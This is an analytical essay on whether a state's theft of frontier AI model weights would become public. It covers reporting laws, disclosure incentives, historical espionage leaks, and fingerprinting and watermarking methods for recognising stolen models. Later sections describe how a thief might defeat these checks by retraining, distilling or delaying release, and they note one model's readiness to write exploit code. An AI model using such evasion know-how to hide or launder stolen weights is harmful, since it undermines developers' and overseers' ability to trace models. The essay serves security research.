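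Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter law in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it causes injury. This would close the main gap in the state laws. But the reports would go to a government agency and be exempt from public-records laws, so even this proposal, from a developer that favours more regulation, would leave the public uninformed.

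Confidentiality is defensible here, because an agency can act on a report without publishing it, and a public report might help the thief or other attackers. But a confidential reporting rule can improve security without helping outsiders learn whether a theft has happened. If all five rules in the table were in force, officials in Washington, Sacramento, New York and Brussels might know about a theft that did not appear in the public record.

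### A theft discovered after six months

Suppose a state copies the weights of an American developer's newest model at the start of June 2026. The developer sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice. Its security staff discover the theft on Tuesday 1 December. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy to hurt people, and the intruders took no customer data.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft to California, because nobody has died or been injured. New York's law isn't in force yet and wouldn't apply to this theft anyway. CIRCIA requires nothing until its final rule takes effect. Under the EU's code, the developer should make a first report to the AI Office by Sunday 6 December, and that report stays confidential. If the developer is a private company, these rules don't require it to tell any American authority that a foreign power has stolen its model.

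In practice, the developer would very likely call the FBI as well, because it would want help identifying the thieves and making sure they were gone, and because the government buys its products. Calling the FBI would not put the theft on the public record.

The outcome could be different if the developer is listed and the securities rule still applies. Suppose its managers conclude on Friday 4 December that the theft is material. They must file by Thursday 10 December, so the public learns about six months after the theft that something serious has happened. If the attorney general grants every available delay, the deadline moves to 9 January, then 8 February, and finally 9 April 2027, ten months after the theft. The SEC could extend the delay again, and the company might leave out any facts the government had classified.

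If the intruders had also taken customers' personal data, ordinary data-breach laws would probably have required the developer to notify those customers. The news would have spread quickly, but the notices would have described the personal data and could have left out the weights. If somebody later died in an attack that used the stolen model, California's 15-day deadline would apply once the developer discovered the connection.

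### What victims do when they have a choice

Since the law leaves so much to the developer, the behavior of other victims is a useful guide. Most of the evidence omits attacks that companies successfully hide, because researchers can count only those that companies announce. Two sources partly overcome this problem.

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that the companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month when the attacks became known, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones.

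Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. This weakens the case for relying on developers to announce a theft of weights, which would be among the most severe incidents an AI company could suffer. However, investors who discover that managers hid an attack may also sell because they trust those managers less. This could explain part of the difference in share-price falls, in which case the 3.6% fall would overstate how serious the withheld attacks were.

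The researchers also estimated from the price movements that companies disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred. Suspicion would matter because it reduces the further loss from confirming an attack. In a simplified example, an attack would lower a company's value by 5% if everyone knew about it. Investors who think it 40% likely have already marked the company down by 2%, so confirming it costs another 3%. If they think it 2% likely, they have marked the company down by 0.1%, and confirming it costs 4.9%.

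If a state runs a stolen model on an isolated network, outsiders have no particular reason to suspect a theft. By this logic, the developer would stay quiet. General claims that Chinese spies are robbing the labs are probably too vague to change that.

The study is a limited guide to AI developers because it covers attacks from before the securities rule of 2023. It also includes withheld attacks only if they eventually came out, so it can't show what share of all attacks companies disclose.

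The other source is the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang that locked up its victims' data and demanded money to release it. Hive attacked more than 1,500 victims around the world, including hospitals and school districts. The FBI secretly got into its network in July 2022, and for seven months agents watched whom the gang was attacking and gave victims the keys to unlock their data. When the bureau announced the operation in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the problem to law enforcement.

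This figure is unusually valuable because the FBI learned of the victims through the criminals, so it could count victims who had told nobody, whom a survey of reported crimes would miss. The 20% refers to reports to the authorities, which are less damaging to a victim than a public announcement.

The figure does not transfer directly to model theft. Many of Hive's victims were small organisations that may have wanted to pay quickly and get back to work, whereas a frontier developer has a large security team and regular contact with the government. I expect such a company would tell the authorities about a state's theft far more often than one time in five. But it could hide the theft from the public more easily than a ransomware victim could, because copying a file does not disrupt work in a way that staff and customers notice.

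Filings under the securities rule give a third, weaker indication. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, cited in American Banker, counted 29 companies that disclosed a material incident in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, and another 50 that used a voluntary part of the same form. So companies sometimes announce incidents they haven't judged material, perhaps to get ahead of the news. But 79 companies in two years is few among the thousands listed, and nobody knows how many incidents should have led to a filing and didn't.

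### Why a developer might stay quiet, or speak

A developer that announced a theft would be admitting that it had lost its most valuable asset. Customers might wonder whether their own data was safe, and investors might pay less for its shares. The announcement would be especially damaging for a company about to sell shares to the public. If the developer had argued that it could be trusted with dangerous models, the announcement would also give its critics a strong case for tighter regulation or even government control.

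Victims also have better reasons to stay silent, at least for a while. If intruders are still in the network, an announcement gives them a reason to hide or to take what they can before they lose access. The first findings of an investigation are also often wrong. The banks' lobbyists add that AI systems could scan public filings for weakened companies and attack them automatically. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told American Banker that calling a filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch", because companies don't have to reveal how the intruders got in. Dalton seems right about a short, general announcement made after the flaw has been repaired. The lobbyists' other main argument, that disclosure gives criminals an advantage in ransom negotiations, doesn't apply to a spy who isn't seeking a ransom.

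The government may also ask a developer to keep a theft quiet. Officials might want to watch the thieves, protect the source that exposed them or avoid a diplomatic crisis. A company that depends on government contracts and on permission to sell its models abroad would find such a request hard to refuse, and would often welcome a reason not to disclose the theft.

However, a developer may expect the theft to become public anyway, because hundreds of people might learn of a serious investigation. A company that announces a theft looks better than one that a newspaper catches hiding it, and Amir, Levi and Livne's figures support this if part of the 3.6% fall was a punishment for secrecy. An announcement also warns other developers and helps them look for the same intruder, although the company could warn them privately.

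A developer can even benefit from blaming a foreign state. American developers have publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, in part because such accusations support their case for tighter controls on chips. A theft of weights would make that case more dramatic. But their openness about distillation is a poor guide to whether they would disclose a theft, because a theft implies that their security failed and distillation doesn't.

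The leading developers have been fairly open about some embarrassing incidents, such as those in which their own models broke into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in at its own systems before OpenAI did, but Anthropic reported problems that outsiders might never have traced to it. OpenAI and Anthropic could present these incidents as research into AI behaviour, which would be much harder to do with a spy's theft of the weights. And when an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the company told its staff but not the public.

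### How likely the victim is to tell the public

Disclosure is almost entirely voluntary for a private developer. The Hive figure suggests that most victims don't report attacks even confidentially, and the study of share prices suggests that companies are least willing to disclose severe attacks that nobody suspects. Frontier developers are probably somewhat more likely to disclose than this evidence suggests, because they have a record of publishing incidents and an interest in drawing attention to Chinese espionage. A reasonable guess is that a private developer that had detected a state's theft would have a 10% to 30% chance of announcing it within a year or so.

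The public is more likely to learn of a theft if the victim is a listed company. Suppose there is a 70% chance of each of three things: the company judges the theft material, no delay or classification hides the important facts, and the filing is clear enough for the public to recognise a theft of weights. Multiplying these gives about 34%. Some companies would also choose to say more than the rule requires. All three inputs are guesses, so a range of 20% to 50% is better than a single figure.

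Most of the period without a known theft falls in the lower range. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, the securities rule took effect only in December 2023, and the EU's reporting duty began in August 2025. Either company could have kept a theft it discovered in those years confidential without breaking any of the rules in the table.

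## Leaks, and how long past state thefts stayed secret

A theft can become public even if the developer kept it quiet or never noticed it. Leaks from the victim's side raise p, the chance that a theft the victim knows about becomes public. Anything that exposes a theft without the victim's help raises u. Both depend on how quickly thefts come to light, because even a theft from early 2023 would be less than four years old.

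### How a hidden theft gets out

Employees can leak only the intrusions their company has detected. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public through such a leak. According to Fortune (2024), the company told its staff in April 2023 that someone had got into its internal messaging system, but it didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times published the story in July 2024. Verdict reports that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and that the intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

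Former employees are often freer to talk, since the company can no longer fire them. Five former Microsoft employees told the Reuters reporter Joseph Menn about a break-in that the company had discovered in 2013. The intruders had got into the database where Microsoft tracked unrepaired flaws in its own software (Menn, 2017, *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*). Spies could have used those flaws to break into computers all over the world.

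Journalists seldom discover a theft on their own, so a news story about one adds to p if the source works for the victim, and to u if the source is a foreign official or one of the thieves.

Prosecutors sometimes name victims who wanted to stay silent. In May 2014 the US government charged five officers of Unit 61398, part of the Chinese army, with hacking five companies and a trade union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* calls these the first charges of their kind against a state's hackers. Three of the victims were publicly traded American companies that hadn't reported the thefts to investors, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Hacking Raises Cyber Attack Disclosure Issue for Companies* (2014). Two of them, Alcoa and Allegheny Technologies, said the thefts weren't material. Investigators may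 learn of a theft before the victim does, but they usually need the victim's records to build a case, so the victim almost always knows by the time of an indictment.

A security firm that gets into a thief's computers can expose a theft the victim missed. McAfee had known about one hacking campaign since 2009, but it learned the full extent only in March 2011, when its researchers found a server that the hackers used to run it (eWeek, *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims*, 2011). McAfee published its findings that August. Spokesmen for two of the victims, the International Olympic Committee and the World Anti-Doping Agency, said they hadn't been aware of the intrusions.

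Foreign intelligence services can also learn of a theft by watching the thieves, though they tend to tell other governments rather than the public. Dutch intelligence got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and warned the Americans about what it saw. Journalists first revealed the Dutch operation to the public in January 2018. Governments have also kept defectors' information from the public. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed a spy ring, and Canada kept this secret until an American broadcaster reported it the following February.

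Disgruntled employees of the hackers can also expose thefts. In February 2024, somebody posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for state agencies, on GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* reports that two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the files were real, and cites an analyst who thought the most likely source was a vengeful former employee.

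### When the public found out

The table gives dates for eight thefts. "Discovered" means that the victim or its government knew of the theft. Nobody has shown that the intruders at OpenAI and Microsoft worked for a state (OpenAI's executives believed theirs didn't), but both cases show how long a company's staff can keep a break-in quiet.

| Theft | Took place | Discovered | Became public | Time from first theft to publicity |
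|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff discussions of its technology | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months |
| Microsoft: database of software flaws | By early 2013 | Early 2013 | October 2017 | At least 4½ years |
| NXP: chip designs and other data | Late 2017 to early 2020 | January 2020 | November 2023 | 6 years |
| Nortel: research and business documents | From 2000 or earlier | 2004 | February 2012 | About 12 years |
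| Alan Nunn May: atomic secrets and uranium samples | 1945 | September 1945 | Early 1946 | About 1 year |
| Klaus Fuchs: atomic bomb design | 1941–49 | 1949 | February 1950 | Over 8 years |
| Theodore Hall: atomic bomb design | From 1944 | 1950 | 1995–96 | About 51 years |
| George Koval: production of bomb materials | From 1944 | 1950s | 2007 | About 63 years |

The Dutch chipmaker NXP learned of its intruders when the security firm Fox-IT, investigating a hack at the airline Transavia, saw connections coming from NXP's network, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*. In its annual report for 2019, NXP wrote that it "became aware of a compromise of certain of our systems" in January 2020 and did not believe the harm was material. It didn't mention China or chip designs. A year later, Fox-IT and its parent company described the hackers'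 methods, which Dark Reading's *'Chimera' Threat Group Abuses Microsoft & Google Cloud Services* (2021) summarised. Fox-IT mentioned a victim in the European semiconductor industry without naming it. Anyone who compared the two documents might have guessed that it was NXP, but the newspaper NRC did not name the company as the victim of a long campaign of theft until November 2023. Shilov's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports that NXP then confirmed the loss of intellectual property, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor.

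Other companies have also disclosed only part of a theft. In its annual report for 2013, Alcoa admitted to past breaches "in which information was taken", but did not mention Chinese hackers. Microsoft announced in 2013 that it had found malware on a small number of computers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Kept Quiet About 2013 Bug Database Hack* describes that statement as playing down the breach. A frontier developer's announcement could be just as vague.

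In 2004 Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, found intruders using seven passwords stolen from senior managers, including the chief executive, according to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012). In 2009 Brian Shields, who led the company's investigation, was still finding spyware on laptops that sent data to servers near Beijing. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) also quotes a security consultant who warned against assuming that the hackers were Chinese. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009 and began selling its businesses. Shields told the Wall Street Journal that Nortel hadn't informed the buyers about the hack, according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years* (2012). The public learned of the hack from a former employee eight years after Nortel discovered it, when little of the company remained.

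The Soviet spies in the wartime atomic project stayed secret for very different lengths of time. Gouzenko's papers exposed Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, within months. American codebreakers reading old Soviet telegrams identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed. The same telegrams led the FBI to Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, in 1950. He denied everything, and the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read the telegrams. Hall lived freely. The government knew what he had stolen but kept it secret for another 45 years, until it published the telegrams in the 1990s. Koval, who worked at plants that produced materials for the bomb, became publicly known as a spy only when Vladimir Putin honored him after his death.

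### What the table leaves out

A table like this can't include thefts that are still secret, so it shows how long the exposed ones took to surface but not what share of all thefts are ever exposed. A historian who compiled the Soviet rows in 1994 would have included Nunn May and Fuchs but not Hall or Koval, and might have concluded that atomic spies are exposed within a decade. The present table may also be incomplete. In 2019 two historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, more than 70 years after he spied there.

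Including recent thefts also makes secrets look short-lived, because a theft from 2023 can be in the table only if it surfaced in under four years. But the cases here are well known partly because they stayed hidden for so long, which biases the table toward long-lived secrets. Google discovered in December 2009 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and it announced the theft about a month later. That case is less memorable as a story about secrecy, but it is relevant to p because Google is now a frontier developer.

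The six victims in the 2014 indictment are a fairer sample of delays, because prosecutors did not choose them based on how long the thefts had stayed secret. The earliest theft from each victim took place between 2008 and 2012, and the median delay before the indictment was about three years.

### Lists of victims from the thief's side

Thieves' own records partly correct for the selection problem because they include victims who never noticed the theft or never disclosed it. Three large collections of these or similar records have become public. None marks which victims had already come forward, but each gives some idea of how few were publicly known.

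The server that McAfee found held logs going back to mid-2006. *Revealed* lists 71 victims that McAfee could identify, and says that many more appeared in the logs in too little detail to identify. It names only four of the 71, which are the United Nations, the secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the two sports bodies mentioned earlier. The rest appear under labels such as "US Defense Contractor #4". Half of the intrusions on the list had begun by April 2008, more than three years before McAfee published it.

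Alperovitch said the public understood the problem poorly because few victims of intrusions disclose them. McAfee sold security software and had an interest in alarming people, but its list supports him. The list may overstate the number of thefts, because a machine that contacts a hacker's server has probably been compromised, but the hackers may not have taken anything important from it. McAfee later removed one supposed victim, a South Korean government agency, which is why early news reports give the total as 72.

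Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) covers the same Chinese army unit as the 2014 indictment. It draws mainly on the firm's investigations for victims, so it misses many organisations that never found the hackers. Mandiant counted 141 victims since 2006, but did not publish a list of their names, and thought it had seen only a small fraction of the unit's activity. The hackers kept their access for an average of 356 days among victims whose intrusions Mandiant could date from beginning to end. They took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, which is as much as the weights of a large model might fill. The report did not identify that organisation.

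If all six victims in the indictment were among Mandiant's 141, the prosecutors named about 4% of them. The FBI agent who led the investigation said the same officers had hacked hundreds of other American companies, according to TribLive's *FBI investigator*. If there were 300 victims, the share would be 2%. Some victims became known in other ways, so these percentages understate how many ever surfaced, but they suggest that an indictment reveals very little of a large campaign.

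Of the three collections, only the i-Soon files came directly from the hackers' employer. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed them in *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) and counted 78 targets, mostly government bodies and telephone companies in Asia. i-Soon offered potential customers 820 gigabytes of data from a telephone company in Kazakhstan as a sample. The BfV extrapolated from this single firm, an ordinary medium-sized contractor, that there must be many similar companies and that a large number of successful attacks around the world had "extremely likely" gone undetected.

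A theft of model weights might be harder to expose than these campaigns. A state that attacked only one developer would give outsiders less to recognise, and it could limit the secret to a few trusted people, whereas a hacking contractor's staff may be badly paid and careless. However, a security firm that found a stolen frontier model would have a far bigger story than another hacked steel company, and even a report that didn't name the victim would make the theft public. But there are so few frontier developers that mentioning the weights could identify the victim, so the firm might refer only to "a technology company" and leave the weights out.

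### How visibility grows with time

Suppose that half of the thefts that will ever surface do so within three years, roughly as in the 2014 indictment and McAfee's list. Suppose also that the chance of a hidden theft surfacing is the same in every month. The share of these thefts that are public after t years is then:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/3)

After one year this gives 1 − 0.794, or about 21%. After three years it gives 50%, and after six years 75%.

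We don't know when a theft might have happened, so the average over possible dates is more useful. For a theft at a random moment in the past three years, the average of F(t) is 1 − 0.5/ln 2, or about 28%. For one in the past year, it is only 11%. The table shows how much these figures depend on the assumed three-year median.

| Half have surfaced after | One-year-old theft | Random date in the past year | Random date in the past three years |
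|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 37% | 20% | 46% |
| 3 years | 21% | 11% | 28% |
| 5 years | 13% | 7% | 18% |

These percentages apply only to thefts that will eventually surface. If half of all thefts never do, the 28% falls to 14%. States have also had the strongest reasons to steal weights in the past year, and a theft that recent would have had the least time to come out.

Assuming a constant monthly chance of a leak is a simplification. Leaks may be most likely in the first weeks of an investigation, or years later when people have changed jobs. Nortel's collapse and the publication of the Soviet telegrams both exposed secrets that might otherwise have lasted longer.

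### Grimes's formula for leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how quickly a secret leaks from the people who share it. His aim was to show that large scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person has the same small chance r of exposing the secret in a year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. (He calls this chance p, which has another meaning here.) If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is:

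φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and calculates the chance that the secret is out after t years as:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

He estimated r from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the time it did, and calculated r from that. The estimates ranged from about 4 leaks per million people per year for PRISM to about 245 for the FBI case.

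The next table applies these rates to a theft of weights that a developer has noticed but not announced.

| People who know | Chance of a leak within three years, lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |

The two leak rates differ by a factor of 60, so the formula is little help in estimating the chance of a leak. Grimes wrote that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable, but at his lowest rate, a conspiracy of a thousand people has only a 4% chance of leaking in ten years.

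Grimes fitted his formula only to conspiracies that failed, leaving out people who kept their secrets, so the true average of r could be much lower. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI shows how much selecting leaked cases can inflate the rate. If 500 people knew about it, Grimes's method gives about 1,600 leaks per million people per year, more than six times his highest figure, but the break-in is available as an example only because it leaked.

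Grimes knew that details of successful conspiracies are rarely available, and he tried to keep his estimates low by overstating how many people knew. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff. If only 1,000 of them knew enough to expose the program, the estimated rate would be 30 times higher. Overcounting lowers the estimate, while using failed conspiracies raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

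The formula also caps the chance of a leak in the first year at 63%, however many people know the secret, because φ can't exceed 1. This hardly affects the small groups in the table, but it makes no sense for a secret shared with a million people. Five weeks after the original paper, Grimes published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), because his formula was wrong when the number of people changes over time. He says the correction doesn't alter his conclusions. He used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), with essentially the same lowest rate, so the later paper is not an independent check on the first.

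Whether people leak also depends on their motives. The insiders in Grimes's three cases exposed practices that they thought were harming others. An engineer who knows that a foreign state has stolen a model may feel no duty to expose the theft, and may believe that silence protects the investigation. However, AI companies' employees do talk to outsiders. The Washington Times reported that insiders from several leading developers discussed poor security with Gladstone's investigators, who refused to link particular problems to particular companies in order to protect the insiders. None of the accounts Gladstone published identified a theft of weights. That makes it somewhat less likely that hundreds of people at one of these companies knew of such a theft for years, but it is little evidence against a theft known only to ten people and the FBI.

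### What this means for p and u

The earlier estimate for p, 10% to 30%, covered only the chance that a private developer that had noticed a theft would announce it publicly within a year or so. If the developer stays quiet, a leak might still expose the theft, and a reasonable range for the chance that one already has is 5% to 25%. The chance is near 5% if the discovery is recent and only a small team knows, and near 25% if hundreds of people have known for two or three years.

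For a private developer, the low figures give p = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.15, and the high figures give p = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or just under 0.5. For a listed company, the earlier range of 20% to 50% raises p to between about 0.25 and 0.6. Leaks matter less than announcements in these estimates, mainly because past thefts stayed secret for a long time compared with the age of the models a state would want.

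The figure for u is lower. McAfee's list and the 2014 indictment each publicly identified only about one victim in twenty after years of hacking, and those hackers had left evidence at dozens of organisations. A careful theft from one developer would leave less evidence, though rival intelligence services have a strong interest in finding it. The chance that a security firm, a foreign government, a defector or one of the thieves has by now exposed such a theft to the public is probably between 2% and 10%. This excludes the chance that someone detects the theft by examining a rival's model.

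## Whether a rival's sudden progress would reveal a theft

A thief's own products might reveal the theft. If a Chinese company suddenly offered a model as good as the best American one, somebody might recognise the original or at least wonder how the company had caught up. The lab official in Gladstone's story found the lack of any such model reassuring. But that lack is evidence against a theft only if the thief would let outsiders use the model, or something made from it, and if those outsiders could tell a stolen model from one the company had developed itself.

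### A copy that outsiders can't use

An intelligence service that runs stolen weights on its own network releases no product, so the developer has nothing to test. Outsiders would see only what the service did with the model, such as breaking into computers, and that would rarely point to stolen weights. Open-weight models have also become good at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, covers an open-weight Chinese model released in June. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and in ten tests it never refused to write code that exploits a software flaw. Anyone investigating a skilled attack would have to consider GLM-5.2 before a stolen model.

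A cyberattack well beyond the abilities of any open-weight model would be more suspicious. On one test of writing attack code, CAISI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. But investigators see the results of an attack, not the model behind it, and a capable state's human hackers could also account for the difference.

### Recognising a copy from its weights

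A thief could retrain a stolen model a little before releasing it, so that it no longer introduces itself as Claude. Researchers have looked for "fingerprints", measurable patterns that survive this kind of retraining. The most public use of one was in a dispute between an anonymous group and the Chinese company Huawei in the summer of 2025.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused Huawei of having built it from Qwen-2.5 14B, whose weights Alibaba had already published.

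A language model consists of dozens of layers, and each layer contains several large tables of weights. In every layer, Yoon and colleagues calculated how widely the weights in four of these tables were spread around their average (the standard deviation). This gave them four lists per model, each with one number per layer. They then measured how closely two models' lists rose and fell together, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the spreads in one model were 1, 2, 4 and 3 and those in another were 10, 20, 40 and 30, the match would be perfect, because the measure depends on the pattern of the numbers and not on their size.

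Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927 on average, while most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The patterns also stayed almost identical when a developer had openly built on an older model, as Nvidia did when it retrained Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

Huawei denied the charge and, according to The Decoder, insisted that it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code, which is common and doesn't imply copied weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Zhang (2025) describes some commentators who objected that standard deviations aren't enough to show that two models are related.

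The objection has some force. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also wrote that the fingerprint had survived Huawei's training on 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which they were trying to prove.

Later research gives some support to the test used on Pangu. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared several fingerprints on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models and found that this test gives high scores to models built from the same original. It is much worse at telling unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series, but that matters less when the accusation is copying. The accusation against Huawei was therefore reasonable but not proven.

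Retraining alone may not remove a good fingerprint. In *SELF* (2025), researchers retrained Meta's Llama2-7B so heavily that its performance fell significantly, yet its fingerprint stayed close to the original's. The method in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also still worked after the changes its developers tried, and it needs only the weight files.

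All these tests require the weights of both models. Anyone could compare Pangu with Qwen because both were public, and Huawei answered the accusation on 5 July, five days after the release. If a thief published a retrained copy of a closed model, only the developer would have the original to compare it with.

Outsiders can do little on their own to verify that a suspect file contains stolen weights. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 claims to have a partly trained Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters, in files totalling 7.7 terabytes. Outsiders could test whether the files load and run, but only Anthropic could check them against its records. An anonymous claim like this is too weak to count as a known theft, and even if the files were genuine, that would not show that a state had taken them.

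### Recognising a copy from its answers

If a thief sells access to a stolen model without publishing the weights, the developer can examine only the model's answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), researchers searched for unusual prompts that make a particular model prefer certain words to others, then checked whether suspect models shared those preferences. Using answers alone, they recognised 94% of the retrained versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B and 88% of those of Mistral-7B, without misidentifying any unrelated model. The rates were similar for compressed versions. These models are far smaller than a frontier model, but a developer could use many such prompts and would have a strong reason to try.

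The developer may also have planted a marker, such as a secret phrase, during training. *CTCC* (2025) describes a marker that depends on a connection between several messages in a conversation, which makes it harder to find by accident than a single phrase. The paper reports tests of whether the marker survived retraining on sets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples.

A state could retrain a model on far more data than those 52,000 examples. Even if each were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 52 million tokens, less than 1% of the tokens in the worked examples used in one stage of training DeepSeek's R1. Some planted markers can also fail after modest further training. *EverTracer* (2025) compares several after such training and highlights the cases in which the marker no longer worked at all. Outsiders also don't know which developers plant markers in their models.

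None of these methods is much use if the thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers and releases only the new one, whose weights would have no direct relation to the original's. The new model might pick up the original's style and characteristic phrases, but so might a model trained on answers collected through ordinary customer accounts. The developer could therefore recognise its own model's influence without knowing whether anyone had stolen the weights.

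### How far behind Chinese models are

Even if nobody can recognise a stolen model, observers might notice that the rival using it had improved suspiciously fast. To judge that, they would need a good estimate of how fast Chinese companies improve without stolen weights.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data through December 2025, American developers built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models followed four to 14 months later, with an average lag of seven months. More recent estimates of the lag also vary.

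| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from any country, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |

Whether a rival's progress looks suspiciously sudden can depend on which measurement an observer trusts. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month. DeepSeek's own report put V4 roughly level with current American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, while CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5 and thought the gap was widening.

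### What kind of jump would stand out

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. In December 2025, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.4 points.

A Chinese company that halved this gap would gain about 4 points on its American rivals. That gain would be hard to distinguish from measurement error, since Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 alone is 149 to 157. The lag has also shrunk to four months in the past without any known theft. A gain of this size would therefore not be good evidence that someone had stolen a model.

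A thief could also avoid a sudden jump by being slow. If a state copied an American model on the day of its release and a Chinese company began selling it seven months later, the model would be about as good as we would expect a Chinese model to be, given the average lag. The theft would stand out only if the company released the model quickly, or if the state had stolen something well ahead of what the American developer was selling.

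The clearest warning sign of a theft would be a Chinese model that beat the best American models at almost everything, because that would break a pattern that held from at least 2023 to 2025. Success at one kind of task is much weaker evidence, as the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. That result contradicted estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. *Kimi K3*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggested that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. But *On Kimi K3* noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

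K3 was also much weaker than leading models at some tasks, whereas a near copy of Fable 5 should be about as good as the original at everything, unless the thief damaged it. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored about 39% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, against close to 90% for some OpenAI and Anthropic models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

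The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible, because a distiller learns only from the answers it gets, and American developers block many answers about hacking. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of the release, which would let Anthropic compare them directly with its own. A company selling a lightly altered copy of Anthropic's model would have had good reason to keep the weights private.

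### Why fast progress has many explanations

Chinese developers can improve quickly for many reasons. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide these into what China produces itself (chips, talent and data) and what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training exercises bought from suppliers, help from American models with research, and espionage, which they put in the same category as researchers returning to China from American companies. Published research also helps everyone, and a team may have a good idea of its own.

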